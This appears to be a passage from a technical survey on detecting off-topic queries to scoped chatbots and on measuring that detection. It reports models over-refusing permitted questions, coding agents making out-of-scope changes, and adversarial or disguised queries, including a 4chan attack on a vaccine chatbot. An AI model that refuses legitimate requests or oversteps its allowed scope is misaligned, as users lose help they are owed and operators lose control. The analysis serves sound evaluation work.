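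The method first converts each document into a vector of 768 numbers and finds the directions in which the documents vary most. It keeps some of these directions, often fewer than 15, and places queries in the resulting space. The simplest detector draws a ball around a new query and assigns it the majority label of the training queries inside the ball. If the ball is empty, the detector flags the query as off-topic. This method needs examples of off-topic queries as well as the documents.

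The main test used logs from VIRA, a real chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the off-topic queries were far-domain, since they came from collections on subjects such as chess, cooking and astronomy. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then tested the same detectors on queries that GPT-4o wrote to provoke harmful answers. Many of these were about COVID, such as "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?", but others, such as "Are some religions false?", were not.

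| Detector | Accuracy, vaccine questions and other domains | Accuracy, generated queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.985 | 0.533 |
| Support vector machine | 0.976 | 0.619 |
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 0.589 |
| Box with a different width in each direction | 0.942 | 0.832 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 versions, from 0.85–0.99 on the first test to 0.53–0.83 on the second. The two columns measure slightly different things, because half the queries in the first test are supported and none in the second are. But a detector with an accuracy of 0.985 on the first test must have flagged at least 97% of the off-topic queries in it, compared with 53% of the generated queries in the second.

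Closeness to the domain probably explains part of this drop. However, the published scores don't separate the COVID queries from the unrelated ones, and some of the labels are debatable. A vaccine chatbot may need to answer the question about microchips, because it is a common worry among its intended users.

Adding generated queries to the training data raised the ball detector's accuracy to 0.937 on a mixture of vaccine questions and generated queries. The detector seems to have done this mainly by recognising repeated questions. The chosen ball had a radius of only 0.01, and only 43.7% of test queries had a training query within that distance. If those were all supported queries and the detector flagged everything else, it would be right on 43.7% + 50% = 93.7% of a test set split evenly, matching the reported accuracy. People often send chatbots the same questions, so such a detector can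 score well on logs, but it would flag a supported question with new wording.

A further test used 150 vaccine questions reworded by GPT-4o and 150 queries from an attack on the chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. A small statistical model trained on the generated queries accepted 134 of the vaccine questions but flagged only 48 of the attack queries. When asked to judge each query, GPT-4o accepted 126 of the vaccine questions and flagged 89 of the attack queries. The small model took about 26 microseconds per query and GPT-4o about three seconds.

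Human raters also scored the assistant's answers to these queries from 1 to 5. Average relevance was 4.71 for the supported questions and 4.37 for the others, but average correctness barely differed, at 4.43 and 4.38. As with the answer-uncertainty methods, checking whether an answer is correct wouldn't have revealed which questions were off-topic.

Distance to documents has a more basic weakness, because a query can be close to a document that doesn't answer it. *ELOQ* builds a dataset of such questions from news articles. A language model extracts an article's claims, hides some of them and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. It then removes any guesses that the article supports and turns the rest into questions. One question is why an American football team drafted a player, but the article it came from discusses the player without mentioning the draft decision. Similarly, a page on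 tsunami warnings could be very close to "Will there be more earthquakes tonight?" without containing an answer.

### A scope written in the system prompt

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's query. It is the easiest place to state a scope, since the operator needs no training data and can change the text at any time.

*OffTopicEval* tests how well models follow such instructions. Its 21 assistants include a banking helper, a hotel-booking assistant and one that helps patients prepare for medical visits. Each system prompt lists allowed and forbidden tasks, gives a standard reply for anything else and includes examples. Every assistant receives 50 questions within its scope and the same 3,351 off-topic questions. Both sets are multiple-choice, so models can't identify the off-topic questions by that format.

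Among the open-weight models in the main comparison, refusal rates on the English off-topic questions ranged from 25% for Llama-3.1 8B to over 99% for Qwen-3 235B and Mistral 24B.

| Model | Supported questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
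| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |

These are mostly far-domain results, because the off-topic questions come from MMLU and few of them have much to do with booking a hotel. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects such as abstract algebra, virology and world religions.

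Some questions are close to a particular assistant's domain, such as clinical questions for the medical assistant, and a few may be within its scope. A small language model filtered the questions by comparing each one with the system prompt of a single randomly chosen assistant. A clinical question could therefore pass because it was irrelevant to the bank's assistant, and then count as off-topic for the medical assistant too.

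The published refusal rates combine questions near the system's domain with questions far from it, so even a very high rate is little evidence that a model refuses the near ones. For example, if 2% of the questions were near an assistant's domain, a model could answer a third of those and still refuse 99.3% overall.

The low scores are harder to explain by closeness, because Llama-3.1 8B can presumably tell algebra from hotel bookings but still answered about three-quarters of the off-topic questions. An experiment with shortened system prompts suggests that part of the problem is that models don't always act on the scope they are given. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of off-topic questions when it received only the first of the prompt's eight parts, and 33% with the first four. In the published banking prompt, those four parts cover the assistant's role and its allowed and forbidden tasks. Adding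 the fifth part, which tells the model to stay within its scope and resist attempts to change its rules, raised the rate to 73%. The sixth, a standard reply for out-of-scope requests, raised it to 85%, but the rate fell to 71% with the full prompt.

Some models also did better with a reminder, placed after the user's query, to focus on the system prompt and decide whether to answer. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 70B refused 98.4% of off-topic questions and still accepted 98.3% of supported ones. But Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for supported questions fell from 73.7% to 37.1%.

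Two models refused fewer off-topic questions after fine-tuning that was meant to improve their refusals. The training data consisted of 2,000 questions for ten other assistants, with half of the questions supported and half off-topic. The refusal rate on off-topic questions fell from 94.2% to 53.6% for Gemma-3 27B and from 59.6% to 2.9% for Qwen-3 4B. An operator therefore needs to recheck an assistant's refusals after fine-tuning it, even if the training was meant to improve them.

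Most models also refused off-topic questions far less often when the researchers disguised them as requests within the assistant's scope.

A brief search found no comparable refusal rates for models released in 2026. Two papers from that year test AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. Without a scope statement, 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, compared with none when a scope statement was included.

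*ScopeBench* (2026) reports less reliable behaviour. Its eight models stayed within a written scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the most capable models varied widely. These agents were under pressure to reach a goal, which can make an out-of-scope action useful. A weather assistant has no similar reason to answer an earthquake question, so neither result is a good guide to how often a current model would answer one.

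### A separate off-topic classifier

The operator can also give the written scope to a separate model, which checks each query before the assistant answers. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes this check as a function F(S, U) that returns 1 if the user's query U is off-topic for the system prompt S, and 0 otherwise.

These detectors take the scope as an input, so the same earthquake question can be on-topic for the Japan Meteorological Agency and off-topic for the US National Weather Service. The operator can change the scope without retraining the detector, whereas adding a class to a classifier with fixed classes requires new training examples.

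Chua and colleagues wanted a classifier that would work before an assistant had any users. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and queries, and trained two small classifiers on some of them. One, a cross-encoder, reads the prompt and query as a single text. The other, a bi-encoder, converts each into a vector and then combines the two vectors. The table compares both classifiers with other methods on about 17,200 of the generated pairs.

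| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each query | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic queries | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbour, with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Similarity between prompt and query | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The simple similarity score missed more than half of the off-topic queries. Its AUROC was 0.89, so a better threshold would have helped. But similarity between a query and a system prompt is a crude measure of scope. The off-topic query "Was that an earthquake just now?" resembles a prompt about storms, floods and urgent warnings, while the in-scope query "Do I need an umbrella?" may share hardly any words with it.

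The trained classifiers would probably score lower on near-domain queries than they did in the paper's tests. The off-topic examples in the paper are mostly unrelated to the assistant's purpose, such as asking a healthcare-policy assistant for a Python program. Chua and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned signals such as overlap in meaning, and an earthquake question overlaps a lot in meaning with a weather assistant's prompt. The test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, although the paper reports similar results on pairs written by other language models.

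The classifiers did worse on JailbreakBench, a set of harmless and harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the cross-encoder and 0.92 for the bi-encoder. This drop is hard to interpret because the researchers paired every request with a random system prompt. Most of the harmless requests were probably off-topic too, but flagging them counted as an error.

The protein help desk's filter shows how the wording of a scope can leave it unclear whether near-domain queries are allowed. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, the filter allows questions about depositing structures, data formats and "structural biology methods", among other subjects, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. The rejected subjects are all far-domain. A question about an experimental technique unrelated to depositing a structure could pass as a question about structural biology methods, even if the help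 desk's documents don't cover it. A weather assistant whose written scope included "natural hazards" would have the same problem with questions about earthquakes.

### Sending only uncertain queries to a language model

Calling a large language model for every query is slow and expensive, so some systems do it only when a cheaper model is uncertain. The system by Zaera and colleagues keeps the intent predicted by a small classifier if the uncertainty score, s, is at or below a threshold τ. If s is higher, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or labels the query out of scope.

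Training this second model requires no off-topic queries. For each supported query used in training, the researchers create one example with the correct intent among the three options and another with only wrong intents, for which the correct answer is "out of scope". The model therefore trains on queries about the assistant's own subjects that don't fit the options, which is close to the near-domain problem. On messages from the company's own assistant, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% when the language model received every message.

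The small classifier can never label a query out of scope, so overall recall depends on both steps:

recall = (share of out-of-scope queries sent on) × (share of those that the language model flags)

The system sent 70% of the fitness shop's out-of-scope queries to the language model at the strictest of three thresholds and 96% at the loosest. The ranges were 84% to 98% for the mattress shop and 79% to 98% for the gaming company. The remaining 2% to 30%, depending on the company and threshold, never reached the only model that could reject them.

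At the most generous threshold, the language model caused most of the misses. Only 4% of the fitness shop's out-of-scope queries failed to reach it. The system caught 74% of all the shop's out-of-scope queries, so the language model flagged about 77% (0.74/0.96) of those it received.

For a near-domain query, however, the first step may be the main obstacle. Suppose the classifier represents "Was that an earthquake just now?" much like its training questions about storm warnings. The query's representation is then easy to rebuild from theirs, so its uncertainty score is low, say 0.04. This is below even the lowest threshold, 0.05, so the classifier's answer of "storm warning" stands, and the question never reaches the language model, which might have detected the mistake.

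Zaera and colleagues don't report which queries stayed with the small classifier, so the share of near-domain queries among them is unknown. The operator could send every query to the language model, but this costs more and, on the three public datasets, gave a slightly lower average F1 than the most generous threshold (0.757 against 0.761). That average also covers supported intents, so it could hide an improvement on near-domain queries.

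### Training on both sides of the boundary

The methods described so far mostly learn from off-topic examples of any kind, or from a general description of the scope. Boundary pairs instead give a model two similar queries that it should treat differently. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Safety for Whom?* to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

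Training only on refusals can make a model refuse too much, because the examples don't show it when not to refuse. In one version, refusals of political manipulation requests rose from 9% to 85%, but wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

To correct this, the researchers took manipulative requests and generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. They added about 5,000 of these to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new requests from each side of the boundary.

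| Measure | Without the counterparts | With the counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Manipulative requests correctly refused | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Wrongful refusals fell from 507 requests to 64, while missed manipulative requests rose from 125 to 189. The counterparts therefore prevented 443 wrongful refusals and added 64 missed requests. If both errors are equally bad, the change is worthwhile unless more than about 87% of the requests near the boundary are manipulative. That threshold would be lower for an operator who considers a missed request much worse than a wrongful refusal.

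This is good evidence that a model can learn a boundary within a subject, but it comes from one topic and mainly one model. The test pairs came from a different set of requests than the training pairs but the same kind of generator, and the researchers hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates between the two. Results on real users' requests could be worse.

The operator of a weather assistant could pair "Is a tsunami coming?" with "Was that an earthquake?" and decide how the assistant should treat each one. The model would learn more about the intended boundary from such pairs than from thousands of recipe requests. It might still not learn how to handle a question about volcanic ash, which can disrupt flights as a storm does but comes from a hazard the assistant doesn't cover.

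## Measuring near-domain detection in a deployment

A detector that handles earthquake questions well may still accept questions about volcanic ash, and a single score for the whole test set can hide this. Suppose the operator of the weather assistant tests a detector on out-of-scope queries, 90% of them far-domain and 10% near-domain. The AUROC is 0.99 on the far-domain queries and 0.65 on the near-domain ones. The pooled AUROC is:

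0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.956

That looks excellent, although the detector ranks about one in three near-domain pairs the wrong way round.

### Why pooling is a weighted average

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one out-of-scope and one in-scope query that the detector ranks correctly. With 900 far-domain, 100 near-domain and 1,000 in-scope queries, there are a million pairs. The detector correctly ranks 891,000 of the 900,000 far-domain pairs and 65,000 of the 100,000 near-domain pairs, or 956,000 in total, which gives an AUROC of 0.956. The number of in-scope queries cancels out, so each group's weight in the AUROC is its share of the out-of-scope queries.

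Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove a more general rule in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*:

AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij AUROC_ij

AUROC_ij compares out-of-scope group i with in-scope group j, and w_ij is the share of all pairs that come from those two groups. If every out-of-scope group is compared with the same in-scope queries, there is only one j, and the rule reduces to the simple average above.

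The simple average fails when each group has its own in-scope queries, for example if the operator tests the phone app and the website separately. Averaging the two AUROCs leaves out every pair made up of an app query and a website query. In a six-item example from Sudjianto and Liu, the AUROCs within two groups are 1.0 and 0.5, which average to 0.75, but the AUROC over all pairs is 0.889.

A pooled AUROC isn't enough to calculate the near-domain AUROC. With 10% near-domain queries, a pooled AUROC of 0.956 is compatible with any near-domain AUROC from 0.56 to 1. Pooling can also rank a detector higher even though it is worse at near-domain detection. A rival that scored 0.96 on far-domain queries and 0.85 on near-domain ones would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.949, although it would be much better at catching earthquake questions.

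### Rare queries and false alarms

The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common out-of-scope queries are, but the operator's workload does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries are out of scope, and the threshold flags 5% of the 9,900 in-scope ones, producing 495 false alarms. If the detector catches 40 of the 100 out-of-scope queries, its precision is 40/535, or 7.5%. Catching 95 of them would raise precision only to 95/590, or 16%.

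The table repeats the calculation for more common out-of-scope queries, still with 5% of in-scope queries flagged.

| Out-of-scope queries in 10,000 | False alarms | Precision if it catches 40% | Precision if it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 495 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 47% | 68% |
| 4,200 | 290 | 85% | 93% |

The last row is plausible. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) describes test sets containing the first messages that users sent to the three chatbots over 15 days. About 42% were out of scope for the mattress shop, 54% for the fitness-supplement shop and 72% for the gaming company. The researchers counted messages in mixed languages or non-Latin scripts as out of scope, whatever their subject. An operator has to measure the out-of-scope share before predicting precision, because differences in this share explain most of the precision gap in the banking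 tests described earlier.

Precision can also stay almost the same while the number of false alarms rises. On the company messages that Zaera and colleagues used, fine-tuning raised recall from 40% to 70% but barely changed precision, which went from 51.4% to 50.8%. For every 100 out-of-scope messages, that works out to about 38 false alarms before fine-tuning and 68 after.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does with a flagged query. Asking the user to rephrase is a minor inconvenience, but refusing to answer a question about a storm warning could be dangerous. In the example with 495 false alarms and 40 correct detections, flagging does more good than harm only if missing an out-of-scope query is at least 12 times as bad as wrongly flagging a valid one.

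### Writing down the scope and its neighbours

A test for one deployment should start from a written scope, because nobody can label queries consistently without one. Chua and colleagues first describe the intended uses and what counts as misuse, then list edge cases such as very short, vague or multilingual prompts. The weather assistant's operator would also need rules for messages that combine two topics, and for weather questions in a language the assistant handles badly. It helps to record language separately from topic, since a detector could otherwise get credit for rejecting a storm question because it was in Hindi.

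The operator then lists neighbouring topics and decides whether each is in scope. In the illustrative table below, the assistant covers only forecasts and weather warnings. An operator with the US Weather Service's responsibilities would probably count the tsunami question as in scope.

| Topic | Out-of-scope query | In-scope counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Was that an earthquake just now? | Was that thunder just now? |
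| Tsunamis | Is there a tsunami warning for the coast tonight? | Is there a storm warning for the coast tonight? |
| Air quality | Will the smog be too bad for a run tomorrow? | Will the heat be too bad for a run tomorrow? |
| Tides | How high will the tide be on Sunday? | How high will the temperature be on Sunday? |
| Climate policy | Will the carbon tax start before Friday? | Will the snow start before Friday? |

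The two queries in each pair differ only in topic, so length, tone and sentence structure can't help the detector tell them apart. A useful measure is the share of pairs in which the detector scores the out-of-scope query as more suspect. If this is close to half, the detector is probably responding to the wording that the two queries share. The test should exclude any pairs that the operator uses for training, and close rewordings of them.

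### Collecting real misdirected queries

Written pairs are good for finding a specific weakness, but they don't show what users send. Chua and colleagues recommend using generated queries before launch, when there are no real ones, and sampling and labelling real queries once the system is live. They warn that generated text can have its own style and that real use may differ a lot. Qian and colleagues add that training on generated out-of-scope examples can introduce spurious correlations.

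Real near-domain queries may be hard to find. If 1% of messages are out of scope and a tenth of those are about earthquakes, an operator would have to read about 50,000 messages to find 50 earthquake questions. Searching the logs for "earthquake" and "tremor" is much faster, but it misses questions like "Did the ground just move?", which may also be harder for the detector. The operator can use searches to collect enough queries on each topic and a separate random sample to estimate how common the topics are.

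An operator who reads only the flagged messages will find false alarms but no misses. Suppose the detector flags 535 of 10,000 messages, and 40 of those are out of scope. The operator also reads a random 500 of the 9,465 accepted messages and finds three that are out of scope. That suggests about 57 misses in total, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 165. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 77%, so a sample of this size is too small to measure it precisely.

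The operator can collect these figures before the detector affects anyone. Qian and colleagues ran their new detector on a random 10% of live traffic for months before users saw its effects. For more than 85% of queries, the classifier's top confidence changed by less than 10%. The researchers were checking that the new detector wouldn't disrupt customers' chatbots. They didn't measure whether the changes were correct, which would have required labeling a sample of the messages.

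### Labels and disputes

Several people should label each query without seeing the detector's score. In *HINT3*, annotators agreed on 73% to 80% of messages, depending on the chatbot. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on unclearly defined intents, some of which still overlapped after the team merged the most similar ones.

Published procedures usually remove disagreements from the final data. *OffTopicEval* had three annotators read each assistant's written policy and classify its supported questions, and kept only the questions on which all three agreed. Gangal and colleagues had a third person settle disputes, while Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues used domain experts. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out ambiguous images. These are reasonable ways to get clean labels, but the disputed queries in a near-domain test are likely to be the ones closest to the boundary.

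Suppose annotators agree that 80 of 100 earthquake-related queries are out of scope and disagree about the other 20. The detector flags 72 of the 80, or 90%, and six of the disputed 20. If the operator later decides that all 20 are out of scope, recall on the full set is 78%. Keeping the disputed queries in a separate group, with each annotator's vote, lets the operator see this difference.

Disagreements between annotators can also reveal gaps in the written scope. If annotators disagree about "Could the storm have caused a landslide?", the operator probably needs a rule about landslides. Some queries, such as "Are we safe here?", may be impossible to classify from the message alone, and the right response could be to ask what the user is worried about.

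A high overall agreement rate can be misleading. If 1% of messages are out of scope, two people who label everything as in scope will agree every time. Agreement within each neighbouring topic is more informative.

### Setting the threshold on in-scope traffic

The operator can choose what share of valid queries to refuse, say 5%, and set the threshold to flag that share of a labelled in-scope sample. The operator doesn't have to guess which off-topic queries will arrive. By contrast, the library from Arshinov and colleagues tunes its threshold with generated gibberish. A threshold can separate weather questions from random letters almost perfectly and still accept every off-topic question about earthquakes.

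The in-scope sample should come from live traffic, not from the detector's training examples, which it often scores as more normal than new queries. The sample also needs to be large enough to set the threshold accurately. With 1,000 queries, a threshold meant to flag 5% could easily flag anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4% of future in-scope queries, or about 360 to 630 false alarms in 9,900.

If the deployed system uses a fixed threshold, the operator should test detection at that threshold. IBM's platform defaults to 0.2, and Qian and colleagues say only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to change it. Chua and colleagues report typical thresholds of 0.4 to 0.6 for their off-topic classifier's probability, based on internal user studies.

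The false-alarm rate should also be broken down by type of question. The overall rate could be 5% while the rate on urgent storm questions is 20%, and these are the most similar to earthquake questions and among the worst to refuse. Measuring the rate on the in-scope halves of the pairs checks for this directly. Questions in slang or with unfamiliar place names should also have their own row.

Businesses often track a chatbot's containment rate, the share of conversations in which quality problems don't lead to a hand-off to a human agent. Qian and colleagues note that unnecessary hand-offs reduce an assistant's value. But containment can't replace the false-alarm rate, because an assistant that confidently answers every earthquake question also avoids handing those conversations to human agents.

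Combining acceptance and refusal into one score hides the trade-off between them. *OffTopicEval* reports the two rates separately, but also gives the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate on plain and disguised off-topic questions. In English, Qwen-3 8B gets a higher combined score than Qwen-3 235B (79.3 versus 77.8), partly because it refuses more of the disguised questions. But it also refuses 12.5% of supported questions, compared with 1% for the larger model, so many operators would prefer the larger model despite its lower score.

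### Results for each topic

The invented results below use a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope queries. A miss is an out-of-scope query that the detector accepts.

| Topic | Queries | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunamis | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Earthquakes | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| Tides | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Air quality | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
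| Climate policy | 50 | 0 | 0% | up to 6% |
| Far-domain | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The pooled miss rate is 75 out of 1,250, or 6%, even though the detector misses most tsunami questions.

Differences this large occur in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested image detectors on each of 64 classes separately. The detector with the best average result missed 98% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A score based on the largest logit beat MSP on average, but mainly by improving on easier classes, with little or no gain on hard ones. They therefore recommend publishing the result for every class along with the average.

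Some researchers use very easy inputs, such as plain black images, as pass-or-fail tests. A detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them as in-domain. An operator could test clearly off-topic inputs, such as recipe requests and random letters, the same way, so that easy successes don't raise the average score for near-domain queries.

The report should list the worst topic's miss rate separately, but that rate may be partly due to chance. If 20 topics all had a true miss rate of 20%, the worst result in a test with 50 queries per topic would typically be about 30%. Testing the worst topic again on new queries gives a fairer estimate. In the table above, the tsunami and earthquake intervals overlap, so it isn't certain which topic is worse, but both are clearly worse than climate policy.

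An oracle classifier can help show whether a bad result comes from the representation or the detection score. In a similar check on the fur seals, a classifier with a "fur seal" label identified 92% of them correctly and misclassified only 6% as sea lions.

If the oracle fails too, the cause could be inconsistent labels or too few examples. The operator must test the oracle on queries it wasn't trained on, keeping both halves of each pair on the same side of the split. Training it on the other topics and testing it on earthquakes would better show how additional off-topic examples might help with a topic nobody anticipated.

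### What zero misses means

The perfect result on climate policy doesn't mean that the detector never misses such questions. If its true miss rate is π, the chance of no misses in n independent queries is (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 to get a one-sided 95% upper limit:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 queries, the limit is 5.8%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives 3/50, or 6%. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for samples of more than 30. The operator would need 299 queries without a miss to bring the exact limit below 1%.

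According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups. No misses in 250 queries, with 50 on each of five topics, would give a limit of about 1.2% for that mixture but about 6% for each topic.

The formula also assumes the queries are independent. Fifty queries made by rewording ten questions contain less information than fifty separate ones. In the extreme case where all versions of a question succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten observations, and the limit rises to 26%.

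The same medical guide includes a question about how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful effects before reporting none. An operator who relies on complaints might not learn about missed earthquake questions, because users who got a helpful answer have no reason to complain.

### Unlisted topics and changing scope

A list of neighbouring topics includes only those somebody thought of. One HINT3 message to the mattress shop asked, "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" All four commercial and open-source platforms in the test treated it as a request to check whether the shop delivered to a postcode. Experts had written the training queries after studying past user questions, and those questions would have been little help in anticipating a pandemic.

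Bitterwolf and colleagues note that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts that might come up. Random samples of live traffic can at least suggest how incomplete the list is. If 12 of 100 misdirected queries are on topics that appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is on a new topic is about 12%. That estimate holds only while traffic stays similar.

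Traffic to a weather assistant can change within minutes. On most days, earthquake questions may be a small fraction of misdirected queries, but after a strong tremor they could be nearly all of them. With the invented results above, the overall miss rate would then rise from 6% towards 40%, even though the detector hadn't changed.

The system's scope can also change. If the operator adds tsunami warnings, the tsunami questions become in-scope, and flagging them becomes an error. The in-scope traffic also changes, so the old threshold may no longer accept 95% of it. Each label should record which version of the scope it applies to, and the operator should set the threshold again after every scope change.

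A test made of single messages can't measure how well the detector handles a conversation. "Will there be another one?" is in scope after a question about thunderstorms and out of scope after one about earthquakes. HINT3 contains only first messages, and Chua and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. To test such follow-ups, the operator would have to keep the earlier messages with each query and label the exchange as a whole.
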